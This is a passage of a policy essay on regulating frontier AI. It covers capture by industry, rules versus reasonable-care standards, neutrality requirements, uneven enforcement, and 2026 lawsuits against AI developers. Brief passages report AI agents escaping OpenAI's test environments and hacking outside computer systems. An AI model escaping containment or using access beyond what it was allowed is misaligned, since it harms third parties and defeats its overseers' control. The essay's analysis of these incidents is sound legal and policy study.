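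Democrats have used letters in similar ways. In January 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet asked technology leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, whether they were trying to buy favour by donating to Trump's inauguration. Altman said publicly that nobody had sent him such a letter when he gave to Democrats. Warren later questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI after the company's chatbot, Grok, produced antisemitic posts. Both were reasonable subjects for oversight, but the right test, as Altman's complaint implies, is whether the senators would have asked the same question about their own side. From January 2027 Democrats will hold the committee chairs and their subpoena power.

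### Do fifty legislatures make capture harder?

Suppose an industry has an 80% chance of stopping a strict AI bill in any one legislature, and ten states are considering such bills. If the outcomes are independent, the industry has only about an 11% chance of stopping all ten. If only Congress may legislate, the industry's chance of stopping regulation returns to 80%. This explains why an industry that wants no rules would prefer a single national decision, even without special influence in Washington.

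In practice, outcomes in different states are not independent, because the same companies, lobbyists and arguments appear in many of them. Some legislators also have little help answering those arguments. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez showed in *State Capture* (2019) that legislators with few staff and little time relied more on ready-made bills from ALEC, a group that brings conservative state legislators together with businesses. State elections are also cheaper to influence than federal ones. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, Meta funded committees for state races in Texas and Illinois and had another $65 million in two committees that had not yet started spending.

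Capturing a small state would do little for a frontier developer. As long as it sells the same model everywhere, it has to satisfy the strictest large state, so influence in California and New York matters far more than influence in most other states. New York followed California's text, which makes compliance easier but also means that a concession the industry wins in California can spread to New York. State legislation on frontier AI therefore makes it harder for the industry to prevent all regulation, but the industry needs to weaken the rules in only two or three states. Until Congress sets its own standard, state legislation still protects against capture better than leaving the decision to Congress alone.

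## Duty of care, reasonable care and neutrality as legal standards

A legislature writing a law on frontier AI has to decide how much to settle in advance. A rule specifies what a company must do, such as testing every large model for 30 days before release. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves an official, judge or jury to decide afterwards whether the company did enough. The people who interpret a standard can favour a company or punish it, so the choice between a rule and a standard affects both capture and politicisation.

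### When a rule costs less than a standard

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two largely by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer before anyone acts. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to predict how a court will rule, and the court then has to work out the answer in that case. A rule is therefore better value when the same question comes up often.

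Suppose a rule on testing costs $5 million to research and write, and $10,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $500,000 to write, plus $200,000 per model for lawyers and experts to argue about it. For 12 models, the rule costs $5.12 million and the standard $2.9 million. For 48, the rule costs $5.48 million and the standard $10.1 million. The two cost about the same at 24 models. If developers release 24 large models a year, the rule has to stay useful for about a year to pay for itself, and a rule for frontier AI may not last that long.

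Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can find out what that is with little effort or expense before they act. Montana, by contrast, regulated speeding from 1995 to 1998 by asking whether a driver's speed was reasonable, as Dickinson notes. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. Montana's Supreme Court threw out his conviction in 1998, holding that drivers could not tell what was legal and that the law invited arbitrary enforcement.

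That was a criminal case, and courts accept much vaguer language in civil law. Reasonable care has been the basic test in American and British accident law for well over a century.

### Duty, breach and causation

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. If criminals used an AI developer's model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed a duty to people who never used its product. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, though they are more willing if the crime was foreseeable.

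The hospital would then have to show a breach, meaning that Halden did less than a reasonable developer would have done. Finally, it would have to show causation, which Halden could dispute by arguing that the thieves would have succeeded with a rival's model, or that more testing would not have found the weakness they used.

A legislature that writes a duty of care into a statute can let an official sue before anyone is hurt, so that nobody has to prove causation. This makes the duty more useful against catastrophes, which do too much harm to be dealt with only afterwards. It also removes a check on the official, who no longer has to find a victim before bringing a case.

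### The Hand formula applied to a frontier model

The best-known account of breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists now usually define P as the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring.

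Suppose another month of testing its model would cost Halden $50 million, and the accident it fears would cost $100 billion. Experts disagree about how much the extra month would reduce the chance of that accident.

| Reduction in probability | Expected benefit of the extra month | Was it careless to skip the month? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |
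| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes |

Halden's conduct is the same in every row. Whether Halden broke the law depends on which expert the court believes, and there is no record of past accidents to show which is right. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If it were $1 trillion, the borderline probability would move to 1 in 20,000.

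Two respectable ways of averaging the experts' estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether Halden is careless. An ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is about 1 in 200, which makes the extra month worth $500 million, more than it costs. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. That gives about 1 in 3,200, which makes the month worth about $32 million, less than it costs.

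Halden also has an advantage in the argument because it knows far better than the court what a month's delay would cost, and it has a strong incentive to give a high figure. In practice, judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic, and instead ask them what a reasonable company would have done. To answer that, jurors still have to form some view of the risk.

The formula works much better when a precaution's cost and benefit are far apart. If Halden could have fixed a known security hole for $20,000, and the fix would have cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, it would have been worth $100 million. Halden couldn't justify leaving the hole open under any plausible estimate of those numbers. A duty of care is therefore well suited to punishing gross neglect, but not to deciding whether a company should have tested for five months or six.

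### California and Colorado give up reasonable care

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, which included mass casualties and certain kinds of damage of at least $500 million. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance", which sounded close to a guarantee. After the industry objected, legislators replaced it with "reasonable care", a term familiar from accident law.

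The bill listed four factors for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None would have been conclusive, and the list did not specify how much testing was enough.

SB 53, the disclosure law that followed in 2025, imposes no general duty of care. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

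SB 53 makes violations easier to prove because a court can compare what a company did with what it promised. This leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike. But companies write the promises themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to six months of testing and stops after five breaks the law, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" may comply after a week.

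Colorado made a similar change. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". It covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing rather than frontier models specifically, but it was the first broad American test of a duty of care for AI. The law never took effect. Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

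Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the state's retreat from its original AI law to scrutiny from the federal government and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and legislators adopted its proposal almost word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Industry had also criticised the old law heavily, but the law had so many other opponents that industry's influence is hard to judge.

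The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care. A business that uses AI to help make an important decision must tell the person affected. If the decision goes against that person, the business has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The person can then ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

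These duties are closer to rules, but they leave the attorney general plenty of discretion. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before a lawsuit, but only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Companies must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Legislators provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an employee, so the office will have to pursue a few violations and ignore most.

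From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many chances to fix a violation it offered. This is a useful but weak check on selective enforcement, because readers could not tell from the totals alone whether the office had favoured its allies in deciding whom to warn and whom to sue.

Reasonable care remains relevant in Colorado. Compliance with the new law is no defence to a claim under other laws, such as those on discrimination or defective products. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they were careful.

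### Duties of care in Congress and in Britain

Members of Congress have continued to propose duties of care while the states retreat from them. The AI LEAD Act, which the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care in designing a system. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a much larger draft that would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

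An older proposal, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, would impose such a duty on online platforms, requiring them to take reasonable care in designing features that might harm children. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would use the duty against lawful material they disliked, such as information for gay teenagers. Some conservatives feared the same from Democratic officials. The bill's sponsors added a clause forbidding enforcement based on users' viewpoints. A House version in December 2025 left out the duty of care.

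Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 began as a plan for a broad duty of care and became a set of more specific duties. Social media and search companies must assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, then take "proportionate" measures against them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in codes of practice. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

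An earlier draft of the British bill also covered material that was legal but harmful to adults, and would have let ministers decide which kinds counted. Many members of the governing party objected that this would suppress lawful speech, and the government removed these provisions in 2022. Ministers kept a narrower power to direct Ofcom to change a draft code for exceptional reasons, such as national security or public health. They must normally publish the direction, and Parliament can reject the resulting code.

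| Law or proposal | Main duty | Who decides whether a company has done enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Reasonable care against critical harm | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Largely the company, when it writes the framework |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Reasonable care against discrimination | The attorney general, then a court |
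| Colorado, 2026 law | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | The attorney general, then a court |
| AI LEAD Act, proposed | Reasonable care in design | A court, if officials or injured people sue |
| UK Online Safety Act | Proportionate measures against listed harms | Ofcom, subject to appeal |

### Adaptable law and unpredictable law

The best argument for standards is that nobody can list the dangers in advance. A legislature that wrote detailed testing rules in 2023 might have focused on biological weapons and missed the hacking abilities that worried officials in 2026. A duty of reasonable care would have covered both without amendment. Dickinson makes a version of this argument for general law, pointing out that agencies can take so long to write a rule that the technology has changed before the rule takes effect.

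Standards are also harder to game than detailed rules. If the law requires a model to pass 500 published tests, a developer can train the model to pass them without fixing similar weaknesses. Under a standard, the developer can't know which weakness will matter to a future judge, so it has a reason to look for all of them.

The case against standards such as reasonable care is that uncertainty about what they require gives discretion to whoever enforces them. Every developer will have skipped some test that a hostile official could call essential but an official friendly to the industry could accept as a reasonable omission. Neither official would have to break the law or explain why another company was treated differently.

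Dickinson's example of the danger is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, an American anti-hacking law that also punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Once nearly everyone used computers at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke the office internet policy had committed a federal crime. People lived with this uncertainty for 35 years, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021 in the case of a policeman who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons.

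This example is in tension with Dickinson's preference for broad standards over detailed rules. The two are easier to reconcile if the main concern is who can start a case. If any injured person may sue, a president or governor cannot decide which companies face the standard. A vague duty is much easier to use as a political tool when a single official controls enforcement. Private lawsuits have drawbacks too, including weak claims that companies settle to avoid a trial.

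### Neutrality as a legal requirement

Requirements of political neutrality leave even more to the enforcer's judgment than reasonable care does. Disagreements about whether a model is dangerous can be tested by whether it later causes harm, but no event will settle whether its answer about abortion or immigration was neutral.

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

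The order responded to a real problem. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founding fathers, and Google admitted that its attempts at diversity had gone wrong. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models on political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats tended to find the answers left-leaning. A government may reasonably refuse to pay for a tool that misstates history, and the order does not control what companies sell to other customers.

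But the survey measured how answers looked to the public, not whether they were accurate. A model that reports the scientific consensus on climate change may look partisan to many voters. An official then has to choose between the order's two principles, and the order doesn't rank them. Its only named example of dogma also comes from one side of politics. The order's wording applies equally to a model with a conservative slant, but an official who wants to please the president knows which slant to look for. When Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" during the 2026 contract dispute, he showed how loosely politicians can use the word.

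The guidance for buyers is milder than the order's title suggests. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask sellers for documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's design and limits, and a way for users to report biased answers. This turns much of the standard into a disclosure duty, which any company can meet whatever its politics. But officials still judge whether a model meets the two principles, and under the order a seller must pay to remove a model if the government ends the contract over a violation.

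Colorado's abandoned law leaned the other way, though each government treated its own position as the neutral starting point. The law exempted systems from its definition of discrimination if companies used them solely to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Supporters could defend this as ordinary outreach, while opponents could see it as the state approving one side's view of fairness.

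China applies a political standard to AI services offered to the public, not just to those the state buys. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", a list of 12 that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, as well as democracy and freedom as the party understands them. Officials say the requirement protects national security and social stability, and have never claimed it is politically neutral.

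Chinese regulators have set numerical thresholds for part of this standard. Under technical requirements from February 2024, a company must keep at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of its model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But an employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the official review for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors for advice, guessed at changes and passed on the second attempt, after months of delay.

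The Chinese tests also show that a precise law can still be political. A rule that a model must refuse 95% of questions about a banned subject leaves a tester little discretion, but it enforces the party's choice of subjects very effectively. Precise rules protect companies from inconsistent officials more than they protect the public from a partisan lawmaker. American companies are much better protected from such a lawmaker than Chinese ones, because they can sue under the First Amendment, criticise the policy and sell to other customers.

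### Safe harbours and who designs them

A safe harbour protects companies that take specified steps from some or all liability. It can make a vague duty more predictable without replacing it, and it limits an official's power to decide after the fact that a disfavoured company should have done more.

Laws differ in how much protection they give a company that follows official measures or rules. In Britain, the law treats a company that follows Ofcom's recommended measures as having met the corresponding duty. A company may choose other measures, but then has to show that they work well enough. Colorado's 2024 law offered only a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to rebut. The presumption was also circular, because a company earned it by complying with the section of the law that required reasonable care.

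The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents on how its model works and what instructions guide it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes broader protection under stricter conditions. Developers that volunteered for oversight by a government-approved private body and met its "heightened standard of care" could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing their models.

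Such a bargain benefits the public only if the extra care prevents more harm than the lost lawsuits would have. If the required steps are too easy, a safe harbour becomes a form of capture, because the industry gets immunity for what it was doing anyway. If they are demanding but out of date, a company may continue taking useless steps to keep its immunity. An expiry date would force officials to review the steps, though it would also give lobbyists a regular chance to weaken them.

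Published guidance is easier to update than a statute. Officials can use it to explain, with examples, what they regard as reasonable, and companies can hold them to it. But officials may also change it quickly to suit a new government. Colorado's 2024 law judged companies' risk programmes partly against the "latest version" of a framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from that framework. A federal government that opposed Colorado's law could therefore have changed one of the standards the law relied on. Companies could have used an international standard instead, and Colorado's attorney general could have approved another framework, though that approval would have moved the discretion from federal officials to state ones.

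Lawmakers can also define reasonable care by what most companies do. This requires few resources, draws on expertise that officials lack, and protects a company from demands that no other company has to meet. But it lets companies set their own standard. Dickinson warns that large companies tend to present their internal practices as "best practices", which rivals with different technology may struggle to copy.

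Frontier AI has so few leading developers that one company's decision can shift the norm. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There are fair reasons for this, since a company's safeguards don't protect people from a less careful competitor that overtakes it. But if the law defined reasonable care by common practice, each company that relaxed its safeguards would make it easier for the next to do so lawfully.

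In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. On that approach, what other companies do is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle the question. An AI developer could still defend itself by showing that its safeguards matched its rivals', and a court could still find that all of them had done too little.

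## How prosecutors, juries and judges apply the same standard differently

Two AI developers can take the same precautions under the same duty of care and end up with very different outcomes. An attorney general may sue only one of them. That company may settle because a trial would cost too much, or lose because of which jurors and judges hear the case.

### Whom attorneys general choose to sue

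Voters elect the attorney general in 43 American states, and the winner decides which companies to investigate. Lawsuits by states against the federal government have become very partisan. The political scientist Paul Nolette counted about 80 suits by groups of states against the Obama administration in eight years, and about 160 against the first Trump administration in four. Attorneys general from the party opposing the president led most of them. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* lists 80 suits that Phil Weiser, a Democrat, filed or joined against the second Trump administration by September 2026.

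Attorneys general from both parties have worked together more often in lawsuits against companies. *Change and Continuity in the Role of State Attorneys General in the Obama and Trump Administrations* (2018), by Nolette and Colin Provost, found that they kept cooperating against corporations while fighting each other over federal policy. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta.

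The first large state action against an AI company was less politically balanced. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. All of the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says this gave the issue "a notable partisan cast", while Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) calls the same effort bipartisan.

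The party count is weak evidence that the states chose OpenAI for political reasons. Both parties care about children's safety, and in 2025, 44 attorneys general signed a letter warning AI companies about it. ChatGPT also has so many users that it would produce more harmful conversations than its rivals even if it were equally safe. To show selective enforcement, OpenAI would need to find a rival that the states had ignored despite a similar rate of harmful conversations.

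Florida's timing may also reflect either an approaching election or a response to new evidence of harm. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June. On 28 September, five weeks before an election for his office, he asked a court in rural Highlands County to stop the company's development work, as the News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems had appeared only days earlier. OpenAI responded to the request by saying it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

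### Who can afford a trial

Suppose a state seeks a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, from a small developer. The developer has a 75% chance of winning, but a trial would cost it $3 million. Fighting would cost $3.25 million on average, so the developer would do better to pay the full penalty, even though it probably broke no law.

A large company might fight the same case to discourage later ones. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter called such litigants "repeat players" and argued that they can spend more on a case than it is worth because they care about the precedent. An attorney general with few staff therefore has a reason to sue companies that will settle rather than the largest ones. But a suit against one of the largest companies could recover billions, which is a reason to bring it. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue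 OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety.

### How hindsight and values change the facts

If a case goes to trial after an accident, jurors judge a risk they know came true. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this knowledge affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave students evidence about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case something jammed against it and caused a flood. Of the students asked to decide in advance whether the city should pay, 24% said yes. Others learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group also learned of the flood but was instructed to guard against hindsight, and 56% of them still found negligence.

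Some of this change may be reasonable. Suppose experts think an AI model is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Before any disaster, their best overall estimate is about 1 in 200. After one, the higher figure is 99% likely to be right, and the estimate rises to about 1 in 100. But the legal test is what the developer should have known beforehand, so jurors would have to disregard the better estimate.

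Hindsight could matter more for frontier AI than for a drawbridge, because cities have records of past floods while a developer has little experience of catastrophes to show a jury. Under the Hand formula, a small change in the estimated probability of harm can decide the case. But the students judged alone, while real jurors deliberate after hearing experts from both sides. A developer can also protect itself by recording, before release, which risks it considered and why it accepted them.

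People can disagree about what happened in a video they have all watched. In *"They Saw a Protest"* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 202 Americans the same video of police breaking up a demonstration and asked them to act as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit. The researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a recruitment centre. People with egalitarian values were more likely to see the abortion protesters block and threaten passers-by, while people with hierarchical values were more likely to see the other protesters do so.

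The experiment measured values rather than party, and it used two causes on which Americans had long taken sides. Americans had not yet divided in this way over AI safety in 2026, when Republican attorneys general were suing OpenAI and Democrats were campaigning for regulation, so jurors in an ordinary negligence case against an AI developer would probably divide less. They might divide more if the president had called the defendant "woke", or if the harm came from a model's answers about gender or immigration.

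Legal training reduces the influence of personal values on some judgments. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan and colleagues gave problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 judges, as well as to lawyers, students and members of the public. The public divided according to their values, but judges with different values mostly agreed. The same judges did divide according to their values on the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana. A judge may therefore be more impartial about what "reasonable care" means than about how dangerous a new model is, and the second question will often decide an AI case.

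### Which court hears the case

Federal appeals courts normally assign three judges to a case at random. *Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues, examined 6,408 published decisions by such panels, on subjects including discrimination and environmental regulation. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted for the liberal side about 52% of the time, and Republican appointees about 40%. In many areas, the party of the presidents who appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote at least as well as the party of the president who appointed the judge. Republican appointees voted more conservatively when they sat only with other Republican appointees, and Democratic appointees voted more liberally when they sat only with other Democratic appointees.

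The gap varied by subject, and the researchers found none in criminal appeals. The results probably apply best to AI cases in which a company challenges a safety rule, since these resemble environmental cases. They are a poor guide to cases without a familiar liberal side. All three judges in the D.C. Circuit's divided ruling on Anthropic were Republican appointees, so party cannot explain that split. However, the judge who ruled for the company in California was a Biden appointee.

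A developer that trains one model for the whole country would have to stop work on self-improving models if any one state court ordered it to, so an official who wants to stop the company needs only one sympathetic judge. Suppose eight state courts each have a 20% chance of issuing such an order. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would issue it would be 83%. The true figure would be lower, because courts read each other's decisions and appeals courts can suspend an order.

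### Why legal limits on uneven enforcement rarely help

Courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it gives officials no standard to enforce. Montana's "reasonable" speed limit failed on this ground. But courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws, partly because, as the Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), businesses can be expected to study the rules that affect them. A developer would be unlikely to overturn a civil duty of reasonable care. It would have a better chance against a penalty for political bias, because courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters for brief nudity and swearing because the regulator had changed its policy without fair notice.

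A company can also argue that officials singled it out, but *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard that is to prove. Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles asked for the prosecutors' records, pointing out that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the local public defender closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused the request because they had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. The defendants therefore needed evidence of unequal treatment before they could see the records most likely to contain it.

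*Armstrong* was a criminal case, but a frontier developer would run into the same difficulty. It has only a handful of competitors, whose safety records are mostly confidential and whose models all differ in some way that an official could call important. Civil regulators have even more freedom than prosecutors. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to delay an order against one car-parts company until the regulator had dealt with its competitors. OpenAI's complaint about policies aimed at one company is a fair policy argument but, on its own, a weak defence in court.

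The law offers even less protection against capture. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they may not review a federal agency's decision not to act. If an agency ignored a violation to please a developer, the people endangered by the violation usually could not force the agency to act.

Judges are even more cautious when the government cites national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims, because the order itself gave a plausible security reason. But companies do sometimes win, as in 2021, when a federal judge in Washington found the Pentagon's evidence thin and blocked it from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The conflicting rulings on Anthropic show that the outcome depends heavily on how closely a judge is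 willing to examine the government's stated reason.

### Does *Loper Bright* restrain agencies or empower judges?

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it for a long time or it draws on expertise.

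This makes politicisation harder in one respect, because an official who stretches an old law to punish an AI company can no longer count on judges to defer to that reading. Under the old doctrine, a new administration could reverse its predecessor's reading of a statute and expect courts to accept both. The Federal Communications Commission reversed itself several times on whether internet providers were subject to its strictest rules, until an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* in January 2025 to settle the question against the commission.

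The best evidence on the other side comes from *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), in which Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,600 appeals court rulings over 11 years. They found that judges' politics influenced rulings much less when the judges applied Chevron deference than when they did not. Without the doctrine, more rulings would probably depend on which judges heard the case. Judges also know less than agencies about the technology. At the hearing in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as her example of a subject on which Congress would rather have experts than courts fill the gaps in a law.

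The decision therefore restrains agencies and moves discretion to judges. That is probably an improvement for a company worried about a hostile president, because a judge must publish reasons, a higher court can correct them, and the president cannot dismiss the judge. The benefit to the public is less clear, because a well-funded industry can now challenge each new safety rule before judges who do not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law, often in a court of its choice.

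*Loper Bright* also leaves much of the discretion over frontier AI unchanged. The Court said that Congress can still give an agency flexibility by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", which a frontier AI law would probably contain. Most export control decisions are exempt from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A court that reads a statute independently can also still agree with the government, as the D.C. Circuit did when it consulted a dictionary and sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic.

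### The November 2026 suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). No American legislature has imposed such a ban.

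The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. That law is one of the broadest standards in American business regulation. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, but they can ask for an order to stop the practice, and a judge decides the case without a jury. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

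- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying powerful models despite a risk of catastrophe
- deploying models that break into outsiders' computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or property. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company's platform, and alleges that OpenAI took days to notice. It then cites the companies' own warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really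 badly".

No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, but under California law they could first argue that the nonprofits have no right to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a medical association's case against the insurer Aetna, so this defence may not end the suit.

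The companies would have a stronger argument on the word "unlawful", because a practice is usually unlawful under this statute only if it breaks some other law. Hacking a computer can break several laws, though the companies would say they never intended it. No statute forbids building a more capable model, so the nonprofits need the nuisance theory for that part of the case. That theory has had mixed results against makers of dangerous products. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted decades earlier, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021.

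The companies could also point to SB 53, in which California's legislature required disclosure about frontier models but chose not to ban them. SB 53 would not automatically defeat the suit, because the state's courts have held that another law protects a practice only if it clearly permits it. But a judge may hesitate to impose a much stricter policy than the legislature adopted a year earlier.

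If the case got past these objections, the judge would have to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify stopping work before the harm occurs. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, but much weaker evidence that the order would help. Amodei's 25% refers to the future of AI as a whole, and a court needs to know how far the risk would fall if these five companies stopped while Chinese and other American developers continued. It might fall a great deal, because the five include most of the leaders, or it might rise if less careful developers took their place. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing before a disaster.

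The judge would also have to write an order that engineers could follow, defining which models count as advanced and when AI assistance becomes self-improvement. A court has no staff to test whether the companies complied, so it would have to appoint experts or rely on what the companies reported, much as an underfunded agency does.

A narrower order seems more plausible than a complete halt. The judge could require stronger containment for AI agents, which would address incidents that have already happened and leave the companies free to train new models. A complete halt would give one trial judge more discretion over AI than any American official has.

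The complaint's use of executives' statements may do harm even if the suit fails, because company lawyers will notice that public warnings about risk become evidence. All of the companies except Meta also already face an opposing claim in the antitrust suit that Scripps News describes, which alleges a slowdown.

### Suits against state AI laws

The nonprofits want a court to restrict AI where legislators have not, but companies and the federal government have asked courts to remove restrictions in existing laws. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has challenged laws in three states.

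| Where | Who is suing | What they want from the court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Four nonprofits | A halt to frontier development at five companies | No ruling by mid-November |
| Florida | The state | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Pending in mid-November |
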